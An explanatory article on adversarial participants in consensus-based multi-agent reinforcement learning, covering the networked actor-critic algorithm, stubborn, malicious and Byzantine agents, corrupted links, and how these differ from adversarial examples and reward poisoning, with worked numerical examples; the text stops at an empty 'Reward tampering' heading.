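# Adversarial agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning: modelling participants that deviate from a shared consensus protocol

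## How agents with private rewards learn a common goal by averaging

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might be robots, sensors in a building or controllers in a power grid. In the consensus-based kind, each agent receives a reward that only it can see, keeps its own running estimates of how well the whole team is doing, and repeatedly averages those estimates with its neighbours' over a communication network. No central computer trains the agents. An agent that follows this agreed procedure is called honest, and one that departs from it, whatever its aim, is called adversarial.

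### A single learner

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The agent also receives a numerical reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent receives more reward over time.

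Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now. The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards under its current policy.

The agent doesn't know $V$ and has to estimate it from experience. The standard tool is the temporal-difference error:

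$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the old forecast, and $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a slightly better informed one because it includes one real reward. Suppose the agent valued its state at 5, received a reward of 1, and landed in a state that it values at 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$, which means the outcome was better than forecast. The agent then slightly raises its estimate for the earlier state and the probability of the action it took there. Methods that do both are called actor-critic methods. The critic is the learned estimate of future reward, and the actor is the policy it guides.

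### Many learners with private rewards

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, applied this idea to a network. In their networked Markov decision process, $N$ agents share one global state, and their actions together determine the next state. Each agent $i$ sees the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward $r^i$. A graph, which may change over time, determines which agents can communicate with each other.

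*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) simulates five agents on a six-by-six grid, each with its own target cell. The state is the positions of all five agents. An agent can move left, right, up or down, or stay put. Its reward is minus its distance from its target, minus the number of neighbours it collides with.

The common goal is to maximise the team-average reward over time. Writing $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of all the policies together, the agents want to maximise

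$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i_{t+1}\right].$$

The inner sum runs over all $N$ agents. This causes no problem when they are all honest, but when some are not, it matters a good deal whether the average should include their rewards.

If the agents sent every reward to a central controller, this would be an ordinary single-learner problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that in sensor networks or transport systems such a controller may not exist or may cost too much, and that communication traffic to it grows with the number of agents. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds that agents may want to keep their rewards private.

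An agent that receives no information from the others will optimise its own reward instead of the team's average. Suppose that, in a team of five, a move raises agent 1's reward by one point and lowers the rewards of three others by one point each. Agent 1 gains from the move, although it changes the team average by $(1 - 3)/5 = -0.4$. Zhang and colleagues make the difficulty precise with a version of the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which a policy should change. For agent $i$, this direction is the average of a product of two factors. The first describes how agent $i$'s parameters affect the probability of its own action, which agent $i$ can compute alone. The second is the advantage, which measures how much better the joint action was for the whole team than what the policies do on average. Estimating the advantage requires everybody's rewards, so the agents have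 to share some information about them.

### One round of the consensus actor-critic

Zhang and colleagues have the agents exchange estimates instead of rewards. Each agent $i$ keeps a critic $V(s; v^i)$, with parameters $v^i$, that estimates the team's value function, and a function $\bar r(s, a; \lambda^i)$, with parameters $\lambda^i$, that estimates the team-average reward for a given state and joint action. In the discounted form that Figura and colleagues later attacked, one round works as follows:

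1. **Observe.** All agents act. Agent $i$ sees the joint action $a_t$, the new state $s_{t+1}$ and its private reward $r^i_{t+1}$.

2. **Take a local step.** Agent $i$ nudges both estimates towards its own experience:

$$\tilde\lambda^i_t = \lambda^i_t + \alpha_{v,t}\left(r^i_{t+1} - \bar r(s_t,a_t;\lambda^i_t)\right)\nabla_\lambda \bar r(s_t,a_t;\lambda^i_t)$$

$$\tilde v^i_t = v^i_t + \alpha_{v,t}\,\delta^i_t\,\nabla_v V(s_t; v^i_t), \qquad \delta^i_t = r^i_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1};v^i_t) - V(s_t;v^i_t)$$

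3. **Update the policy.** Agent $i$ changes its policy parameters $\theta^i$, using the estimated team reward where its own reward stood before:

$$\theta^i_{t+1} = \theta^i_t + \alpha_{\theta,t}\,\Delta^i_t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t;\theta^i_t), \qquad \Delta^i_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t;\lambda^i_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1};v^i_t) - V(s_t;v^i_t)$$

4. **Send.** Agent $i$ sends $\tilde\lambda^i_t$ and $\tilde v^i_t$ to its neighbours. The policy parameters stay at home.

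5. **Average.** In the consensus step, agent $i$ replaces its estimates with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

$$\lambda^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda^j_t, \qquad v^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde v^j_t$$

The step sizes $\alpha_{v,t}$ and $\alpha_{\theta,t}$ are small positive numbers that shrink over time and set how far each update moves an estimate. The gradients $\nabla$ give the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the quantity that follows.

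The algorithm uses two temporal-difference errors, one for the critic and one for the policy. The critic learns from $\delta^i$, which contains the agent's private reward. Lee and Panagou (2026) point out in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these local steps are generally biased with respect to the team's goal, and that averaging compensates for the bias. The agents do not average their policies, so the policy gets no such correction. It needs an error that is already based on the team's reward, which is why the agents learn $\bar r$.

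Agents each fit $\bar r$ to their own reward but end up with the team's average reward, because they jointly minimise the sum of their private squared errors. The number $x$ that minimises $\sum_i (x - r^i)^2$ is the mean of the $r^i$, so the agents find the average without any of them computing it directly.

The original algorithm of Zhang and colleagues maximises the long-run average reward per step, with no discount factor. Each agent tracks that average with one more number $\mu^i$, which it also shares and averages, and the error becomes $r^i_{t+1} - \mu^i_t + V(s_{t+1};v^i_t) - V(s_t;v^i_t)$. The rest of the round is the same.

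### What the weights must satisfy

The number $c_t(i,j)$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s message, and it is zero if the two have no link. The weights form a square matrix with one row per receiving agent. The matrix is row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and every row sums to one, which means that each agent takes a weighted average. Each agent can ensure this for its own row without coordinating with the others. The matrix is doubly stochastic if every column also sums to one, so that each agent has the same total influence on the network.

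The columns determine which average the network finds. Suppose two agents have constant rewards 0 and 3. The first splits its weight evenly between the two, while the second keeps 3/4 for itself and gives 1/4 to the first. Both rows sum to one, but the columns sum to 3/4 and 5/4. If the agents alternate small local steps with averaging, they agree on 2 instead of the mean, 1.5, because the second agent's reward counts twice as much as the first's.

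Zhang and colleagues require slightly less than double stochasticity. The rows of the weight matrix must sum to one in every round, but the columns need to do so only on average over the randomness in the weights, which allows for links that occasionally fail. Every non-zero weight must also stay above some fixed positive number, and the network must be connected in a suitable average sense so that information can reach every agent. One way to set the weights using only local knowledge is the Metropolis rule. Agents $i$ and $j$ give each other the weight $1/(1 + \max(d_i, d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of agent $i$, and each agent keeps the remainder for itself. The resulting matrix is symmetric and therefore doubly stochastic.

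### Five honest agents

To illustrate the averaging, suppose five agents are all linked to each other, as in the simulations of Figura and colleagues. Each has four neighbours, so the Metropolis rule sets every weight to 1/5. There is one state and one action, so there is no policy to learn, and each agent estimates a single number $x_i$, the team-average reward. The private rewards are constant at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. Their mean is 4, but no agent is given this value.

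In each round agent $i$ takes a local step and then averages:

$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \alpha_t (r_i - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \tfrac15\left(\tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2 + \tilde x_3 + \tilde x_4 + \tilde x_5\right).$$

Let all estimates start at 0 and let the step size in round $t$ be $1/(t+1)$.

| Round | Step size | Estimates after the local step | Estimate of every agent after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
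| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.67, 2, 2.33, 3.33, 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.25, 2.5, 2.75, 3.5, 4 | 3 |

Once the agents agree on a common value $x$, the next round moves it to $x + \alpha_t(4 - x)$, because averaging the five local updates moves $x$ towards the average reward, 4. Each round multiplies the gap between $x$ and 4 by $1 - \alpha_t$. With these step sizes, the gap is $4/(t+1)$ after $t$ rounds, which is 1 after three rounds and 0.04 after ninety-nine. All five estimates therefore converge to 4. Without averaging, agent 1 would have converged to 1 and agent 5 to 8.

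On a sparser network, one round of averaging does not produce full agreement. The agents still reach agreement over time, because averaging keeps mixing their estimates at a steady rate while the local steps, which pull the estimates apart, shrink.

The example also shows a limit to the method's privacy. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that the shared estimate of the team reward doesn't reveal any individual's reward function. However, the messages can reveal it, at least in a network this simple. In round 2, everybody knows that agent 5 started from 2, used a step size of 1/3, and sent 4, so its reward must have been $2 + 3 \times (4 - 2) = 8$.

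### Why the critic learns faster than the policy

Real policies add a second difficulty, because the critic estimates the value of the current policies while those policies keep changing. If they changed as quickly as the critic learned, each agent would adjust its behaviour using value estimates for policies the team no longer used.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this through the step sizes. Both sequences must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can move as far as necessary, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio $\alpha_{\theta,t}/\alpha_{v,t}$ must also go to zero. Steps of $1/t^{0.6}$ for the critic and $1/t^{0.9}$ for the policy satisfy these conditions. The policy's step is then about 13% of the critic's at iteration 1,000 and under 2% at iteration one million. Eventually the policies barely change on the timescale of the critic's updates,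 so the proof treats them as fixed while establishing where the critic converges, and then analyses how they change.

That proof requires this, but most implementations use step sizes of the same order for both, according to *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022).

### QD-learning, the tabular relative

The idea of learning by averaging is older than the actor-critic version. Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, built it on Q-learning, a method that stores one number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action: the discounted total to expect from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. They count costs where others count rewards, so their agents minimise. When the pair $(s,a)$ comes up, agent $i$ updates its entry by

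$$Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow Q^i(s,a) - \beta \sum_{j} \left(Q^i(s,a) - Q^j(s,a)\right) + \alpha\left(c^i + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^i(s',a') - Q^i(s,a)\right),$$

where $j$ runs over its neighbours and $c^i$ is its private cost. The first correction pulls the entry towards the neighbours' entries, and the second is a temporal-difference error. Agents thus exchange action values directly, and both corrections happen in a single update.

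Both weights shrink as visits to the state-action pair accumulate, but $\alpha$ shrinks faster. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ therefore grows without limit, and agreement eventually outweighs private experience. In the actor-critic version, the averaging weights don't shrink.

Kar and colleagues also have a remote controller choose the actions, as a thermostat might in a building full of temperature sensors, while the agents only learn how good its choices are on average. If every state-action pair comes up infinitely often and the network is connected on average, every agent's Q-table converges to the optimal values with probability one. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) takes this result as its starting point.

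A table takes a lot of memory. The five-agent grid has about 60.5 million states and 3,125 joint actions, so each agent would have to store about 189 billion numbers. Parameters such as $v$ and $\lambda$ are used to avoid storing a table this large.

### What honest agents are guaranteed

For the actor-critic version, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence when both estimates are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features of the state or of the state and joint action. If the policies stay fixed, all agents' parameters converge to the same limits with probability one. The critic converges to the same limit as an ordinary temporal-difference learner that had every agent's rewards. If the policies change as well, they converge to a point where the updates balance out. That point is close to a local optimum of the team's goal if the linear estimates fit well.

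A local optimum can be a poor one. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a closely related setting. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$. They earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing otherwise. If each starts out choosing $a$ with a probability below one third, following the gradient leads both to settle on $b$ and earn 1 instead of 2, even though neither is adversarial. The fair baseline for an adversary's damage is therefore the result that the same learners would have reached without it, which may fall well short of the best possible result.

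The theorem does not cover neural networks. In the grid simulations, which used them, all five agents learned near-optimal policies within 200 episodes when none deviated. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small grid.

All of this assumes that every agent carries out every step. Each one computes its local step from its true reward, sends the resulting parameters to its neighbours, averages the parameters it receives using the agreed weights, and updates its policy by the common rule. The agents must also use the same features, or averaging their parameters would make no sense. Zhang and colleagues don't list compliance with these steps as an assumption, since it is part of the algorithm's definition, but Lee and Panagou do. Zhang and colleagues also count robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of decentralised learning. Doing without a central controller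 does remove one obvious target, but their theorem doesn't cover an agent that skips a step, and a single agent that skips the averaging can turn the whole network to its own goal.

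## Stating how an agent deviates

Modelling an adversarial agent requires specifying which steps of the agreed protocol the agent changes and what it does instead.

### Five places to deviate

In each round an agent reads its reward, takes a local step, sends its parameters, averages what it receives, and acts. It can deviate at any of these points. The table gives the rules for the critic's parameters $v$, and the rules for the reward estimate's parameters $\lambda$ have the same form.

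| Step | Honest agent $i$ | Adversarial agent $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reward | Uses its true reward $r^i_{t+1}$ | Uses a number $\hat r^i_{t+1}$ of its own choosing |
| Take the local step | $\tilde v^i_t = v^i_t + \alpha_{v,t}\,\delta^i_t\,\nabla_v V(s_t;v^i_t)$ | Any other update, such as $\tilde v^i_t = v^i_t$, which ignores new experience |
| Send | Sends $\tilde v^i_t$ to every neighbour | Sends $m^{i\to j}_t$ to neighbour $j$, which may be false and may differ from one neighbour to the next |
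| Average | $v^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde v^j_t$ | $v^i_{t+1} = \tilde v^i_t$, or any other rule |
| Act | Follows $\pi^i$ and updates it with the team error $\Delta^i_t$ | Follows any policy |

An agent's neighbours see only the parameters it sends and the actions it takes, not its reward, its local step or its averaging. Every deviation therefore reaches the honest agents through messages, actions or both. The strongest adversary model in use allows any messages and any actions. Narrower models are still useful because they limit which messages can occur, which often makes it possible to calculate where the network ends up.

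### From a false reward to arbitrary messages

The mildest adversary follows every step of the protocol but uses a false reward. Figura and colleagues, in their paper on attacks, point out that an adversary can spread false information about the whole network's performance this way. Its neighbours can't detect this from its behaviour, because an agent that runs the protocol on a false reward behaves exactly like an honest agent that really has that reward.

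Averaging reduces the effect of a false reward. In the earlier example with constant rewards of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the agents converged to the mean, 4. If agent 1 uses 11 instead of its true reward of 1, they converge to $(11+2+3+6+8)/5 = 6$, so overstating its reward by 10 raises the estimate by only 2. Agent 1 can bring the network to any value $x$ by using the reward $5x - 19$, but to do this it must know that the other four rewards add up to 19.

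A stubborn agent avoids this dilution by refusing to average. It sends its estimates to its neighbours but ignores theirs. In the notation of the weight matrix, $c_t(i,i) = 1$, and since every row sums to one, all the other weights in that row are zero. If agent 1 is stubborn in the fully linked five-agent network, the matrix becomes

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5\\ 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5\\ 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5\\ 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 & 1/5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

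The rows still sum to one, but the first column now sums to 9/5 and the others to 4/5, so the network no longer computes the true mean.

A stubborn agent can become fully selfish by skipping only the line of the algorithm that brings in other agents' information. It can still use its true reward and send its real estimates. Its estimate of the team reward then converges to its own reward, so the agreed policy rule makes it pursue its own return.

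The ordering is not quite strict between agents that falsify rewards and agents that make up their messages. In the one-number example, an agent that could choose a new false reward of any size in every round could send any number. With a step size of 1/100 and a current estimate of 4, it would need a reward of 104 to send 5. The required reward grows as the step size shrinks, so this method stops working under the bounded rewards that the convergence proofs assume. When the estimates are linear with many parameters, a false reward can also move the parameters only along the direction set by the current features, whereas an agent that makes up its messages can choose each parameter separately.

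*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) defines a malicious agent as one that sends the same value to all its neighbours at every step, but at least once updates that value by a rule other than the agreed one. Stubborn agents meet this definition, and so do agents with false rewards if the agreed rule includes using the true rewards.

A Byzantine agent can also send different information to different neighbours, and in a network that learns, it can act on the environment too. Figura and colleagues include both abilities in Definition 1 of their later paper on resilient learning, where a Byzantine agent "communicates arbitrary and generally distinct information to each of its neighbors" and follows an arbitrary policy. LeBlanc and colleagues' definition has no counterpart to the policy because the nodes they study only hold and exchange values.

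An agent that can send different messages to different agents can make them disagree. Suppose agents 2 to 5 all hold the value 4 after their local steps. If agent 1 sends 0 to everybody, each of them averages to $(4 \times 4 + 0)/5 = 3.2$. If it instead sends 20 to agents 2 and 3, and $-20$ to agents 4 and 5, then agents 2 and 3 move to 7.2, and agents 4 and 5 move to $-0.8$. The average of the four is 3.2 either way, but the conflicting messages create a gap of 8 between the two pairs.

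### Generals, traitors and broadcasts

The idea of a component that sends conflicting information comes from work on reliable computers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that one such processor can defeat any traditional procedure for getting three processors to agree. Until then, people had generally assumed that a system of three could tolerate one faulty member.

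The name "Byzantine" came two years later, from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In it, the divisions of an army are camped around a city, and their generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Loyal generals do what the algorithm prescribes, while traitors may do anything they wish. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that the generals were originally Albanian, because Albania was then so closed that he thought no Albanian would be around to object. A colleague, Jack Goldberg, persuaded him to find another name. One of the proofs in the published paper still uses Albanian generals.

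The argument for three generals shows why conflicting messages are hard to handle. Suppose a commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander's order, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 must retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things. Lamport and colleagues extend this result to show that agreement requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal, unless the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

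The milder, malicious type suits networks whose physical design prevents an agent from sending conflicting messages to its neighbours. If agents broadcast by radio or observe one another through sensors, all neighbours receive the same information, and LeBlanc and colleagues introduce malicious nodes with such networks in mind. Separate point-to-point links allow Byzantine behaviour. LeBlanc and colleagues stress that the two types differ only in whether they can send conflicting messages, so every malicious node is also Byzantine, but not the other way round.

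Their 2013 definitions are a convenient reference, but the distinction is slightly older. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos had already drawn it in *Low Complexity Resilient Consensus in Networked Multi Agent Systems with Adversaries*, where both types are omniscient, and it appears again in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012). Usage in the learning literature is less consistent. Figura and colleagues call the adversary in their attack paper malicious, which fits the definition in that it sends the same values to everyone, but the word can also suggest an intent to harm, which the definition doesn't require.

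### Corrupted links between honest agents

Messages can go wrong even if no agent deviates. In a Byzantine edge attack, something alters or drops messages on the way from one agent to another. Lee and Panagou write $m_i(t)$ for the message agent $i$ sends and $m_i^{i\to j}(t)$ for the copy that reaches agent $j$. The link is under attack when

$$m_i^{i\to j}(t) \neq m_i(t).$$

Their agents all follow the protocol. They also relay their neighbours' messages, and an attacker can corrupt at most $F$ communications, original or relayed, in each time step. In the related paper on Q-learning, Lee and Panagou instead allow $F$ attacked links in each round of communication, and a time step can contain several rounds. An attack on one link can mislead the agents at both ends, so up to $2F$ agents may receive corrupted information in a round.

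An attacker that can only corrupt links is weaker than a Byzantine agent. To imitate the false messages of a Byzantine agent 1 in the five-agent network, it would have to corrupt all four of agent 1's links in every round. Even then, agent 1 would still choose its actions by the agreed rule, and its reward would still be a legitimate part of the team average. However, the attacked links can change from one step to the next, so the damage need not stay around one agent. Lee and Panagou accept the narrower model because it allows stronger guarantees.

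### What the adversary wants

Figura and colleagues give the adversary in their attack paper a definite goal. If agent $j$ is the adversary, it maximises its own discounted return,

$$J^- = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r^j_{t+1}\right],$$

where $r^j$ may be its true reward or one that it has falsified. If the reward is true, the agent is selfish and may bear the others no ill will. How much harm it does then depends on how far its interests conflict with theirs. If its reward happened to rise and fall with the team average, the honest agents might lose very little by following it.

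In the later paper, Figura and colleagues let the adversaries maximise an arbitrary objective $J^-(\pi^-,\pi^+)$, where $\pi^-$ is the adversaries' joint policy and $\pi^+$ is the honest agents'. The honest agents may not know this objective. The analysis does not need to assume anything about it, because a defence that works against every possible message and policy works whatever the adversaries are trying to achieve.

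A specific goal becomes necessary again when somebody wants to simulate an attack, because the simulated adversary has to do something in particular. The same paper simulates three kinds:

- A greedy agent sends its parameters but accepts none, and trains its policy on its true reward. This is a stubborn agent pursuing its own return.
- A faulty agent sends constant parameters and never updates them, although it goes on adjusting its policy.
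- A strategic agent has global knowledge of the problem and tries to minimise the honest agents' return while maximising its own. It trains the estimates it shares on the reward $-\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+} r^i$, where $\mathcal N^+$ is the set of honest agents and $N^+$ their number. It keeps a separate, private critic to guide its own actions.

Of the three simulated adversaries, the strategic agent comes closest to maximal harm, but Definition 1 allows worse. It pushes the network towards a fixed bad goal, whereas a worst-case adversary would also tailor its messages to the defence it faced. As the paper describes them, none of the three sends different parameters to different neighbours, so in LeBlanc and colleagues' terms they are malicious, although the theorem covers Byzantine adversaries.

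The faulty agent counts as adversarial even though it has no aim in sending constant parameters, because the definitions concern only what an agent does. A jammed processor that sends 7 forever and a saboteur who chooses to send 7 forever have the same effect on their neighbours, so a guarantee that covers one covers the other. Lamport and colleagues were themselves concerned with malfunctioning components and used traitors to describe them. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) extends a result about constant values to arbitrary updates. One node that holds a constant value can disrupt ordinary averaging, so a node that may update arbitrarily can too, since holding a constant value is one of the things it may do.

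An agent that crashes may send nothing, and the averaging formula doesn't cover missing messages, so the honest procedure is incomplete without a rule for them. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver can detect a missing message, and have it use a default order, "retreat". A learning network needs an equivalent rule, such as dividing the silent agent's weight among the others.

Treating faults as potential attacks is safe but pessimistic. A broken sensor is unlikely to send the most damaging numbers possible, so a designer concerned only with broken sensors may add protection the network doesn't need. However, surviving random faults is poor evidence that a network would survive a deliberate attack.

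### What the honest agents should aim for

Lamport and colleagues also required that a few traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They said this is hard to formalise because it requires defining a bad plan, and they didn't attempt it. LeBlanc and colleagues settle this for plain averaging by requiring the normal nodes to agree and to stay within the range of their own initial values. That requirement is too loose for a team that must choose good actions. If the honest agents' rewards are 2, 3, 6 and 8, their mean is 4.75, but the requirement allows any estimate between 2 and 8, which could lead to quite different decisions.

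In the attack paper, Figura and colleagues define the honest agents' goal as the average return of all $N$ agents, including the adversary. In the later paper, they average over the honest agents only, and look for

$$\pi^+_* = \arg\max_{\pi^+} J^+(\pi^+,\pi^-), \qquad J^+ = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+} J^i,$$

where $J^i$ is agent $i$'s own discounted return. The honest agents choose $\pi^+$, but have to take $\pi^-$ as they find it. The target is thus the best they can do given how the adversaries act, which may be a good deal worse than what they could achieve if there were no adversaries.

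Suppose four honest robots must jointly choose one of three routes. An adversary, agent 1, always blocks a corridor and receives a reward when the robots pass its depot.

| Route | Honest mean if agent 1 were absent | Honest mean with agent 1 present | Agent 1's reward | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Ring road | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Past the depot | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

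Each target leads to a different route. The average over all five robots is highest for the route past the depot, at $(4\times5+10)/5 = 6$ (last column). The average over the honest robots, given what agent 1 does, is highest for the ring road. The corridor would be best if agent 1 were absent, but the honest robots would get 2 there instead of the expected 10 because agent 1 is present.

The average reward over all agents has a weakness as the objective for a defence, because it includes the adversary's reward, which the adversary may have falsified. If agent 1 claimed a reward of 100 whenever the others used the corridor, the corridor's average would rise to $(4\times2+100)/5 = 21.6$, and honest robots that maximised the stated goal perfectly would walk into the blockage. Including the adversary's reward mattered less in the attack paper, where the adversary overrides the common goal anyway.

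The plan for a world without adversaries fails for a different reason. Even if the robots ignored every false message, agent 1 would still be standing in the corridor. Its actions cause the drop from 10 to 6, so filtering messages cannot recover those 4 points. If false messages also sent the robots past the depot, the robots would lose another point, from 6 to 5, which a filter could recover. Comparing an attacked network only with an attack-free one combines the two losses.

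The honest agents can't calculate the later target, $J^+$, directly because they don't know who is honest. The best policy under $J^+$ is also fixed only if $\pi^-$ is fixed. If agent 1 moved to the ring road whenever the others did, for example, the best route would keep changing. The paper's convergence theorem for policies therefore assumes that the adversaries' policies eventually settle, which Definition 1 doesn't require.

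Leaving out the adversary's reward is easier to justify for a saboteur than for a faulty agent. If a robot's radio is broken, its owner may still want it to reach its destination, and would reasonably want its reward to count. Edge attacks don't raise this problem because all agents are honest, and Lee and Panagou average the rewards of all agents.

### A specification for the five-agent network

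The worked example below uses the simulation in Figura and colleagues' attack paper. Every entry follows that paper except the honest target, which comes from their later paper. The original simulation instead uses the average over all five agents.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Environment | A six-by-six grid with random starting positions; an episode ends after 1,000 steps or when all agents reach their targets |
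| Communication | Every agent has a link to every other, and the links stay fixed |
| Honest agents | Agents 2 to 5, which give every agent the weight 1/5 and don't know that an adversary is present |
| Adversary | Agent 1, throughout training |
| Reward it uses | Its true reward: minus the distance to its target, minus its collisions |
| Its local step | As agreed |
| Its messages | Its actual parameters $\tilde\lambda^1_t$ and $\tilde v^1_t$, the same to all neighbours |
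| Its averaging | None: $c(1,1)=1$ and $c(1,j)=0$ for $j=2,\dots,5$ |
| Its policy | The agreed update rule, applied to its own unaveraged estimates |
| Its objective | Its own discounted return |
| What it needs to know | The state, the joint action and its own reward |
| Honest target | The highest mean return for agents 2 to 5, given agent 1's policy |

Agent 1 departs from the agreed procedure only in the averaging row. A Byzantine agent 1 could send any message $m^{1\to j}_t$ to each neighbour $j$ and follow any policy $\pi^1$, so the rows for its reward, local step, averaging and objective would no longer restrict anything. To model an edge attack, one would make agent 1 honest, add its reward to the target, and state how many messages an attacker can corrupt per time step.

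## How a deviating participant differs from adversarial examples, poisoned data and reward tampering

The adversary that Figura and colleagues describe is one of the learners. They contrast this with data poisoning, in which an outsider changes the data or rewards that a learner sees. Several other well-known attacks also mislead learning systems, but they rest on different assumptions, so a defence against one may do nothing against another.

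### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that maximised the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. If $x$ is the original and $\tilde x$ the altered version, the attacker usually has to keep

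$$\|\tilde x - x\| \le \epsilon,$$

where the left side measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a small number fixed in advance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term by this closeness to a real input.

Policies have the same weakness because they also map inputs to outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that policies trained on four Atari games with three algorithms were all vulnerable to attack to some degree.

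When the target is a team, the attacker is also limited in how many agents it can reach. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies trained teams that must keep a safety cost below a threshold. The attacker can alter what $m$ of the agents observe, each by at most $\epsilon$, but does not change any agent's policy. It works out which actions by those agents would do the most harm, allowing for the other agents' efforts to compensate, and then looks for small changes to the observations that produce those actions. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added safety cost that grows roughly with the square of $m$ but only linearly with $\epsilon$.

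### Poisoned data and rewards

Data poisoning changes what the victim learns. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses the video game Pong to illustrate how this differs from adversarial examples. An attacker who alters a few pixels during play may make the agent move down instead of up, but the policy $\pi$ is still the one it learned. A poisoner alters the training data before the agent learns from it, which changes $\pi$ itself.

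Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and has the whole training record, a list of states, actions, rewards and next states. It may change only the rewards, from $\mathbf r^0$ to $\mathbf r$, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ at the lowest cost:

$$\min_{\mathbf r}\ \|\mathbf r - \mathbf r^0\| \quad\text{such that } \pi^\dagger \text{ is the only optimal policy given } \mathbf r.$$

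One of their examples has two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while moving once and then staying is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent should stay. The attacker wants the agent always to move, and wants moving to look better than staying by at least 1. The record has four entries, one for each state and action. The smallest change that achieves this is to swap the rewards, so that staying appears to earn 0 and moving 1. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the whole change has a Euclidean size of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$.

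Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can teach this kind of learner any policy by changing the rewards, because the attacker can set the reward for each state and action separately. Learners that generalise may be harder to poison. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They count an attack as feasible only if the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. To stay within that limit, the attacker must leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged and make all other actions look worse.

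An attacker cannot always make a target action look better than its rival while leaving the target's reward unchanged. Suppose each action's reward is its single feature multiplied by a shared weight of 0.6. If the feature is 0.5 for the target and 1 for the rival, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. Leaving the target's reward at 0.3 fixes the weight at 0.6, which fixes the rival's reward at 0.6, so no attack that makes only small total changes to the rewards can make the target look better. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that a standard learner with no special defences is safe from such attacks in environments like this.

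### Reward tampering

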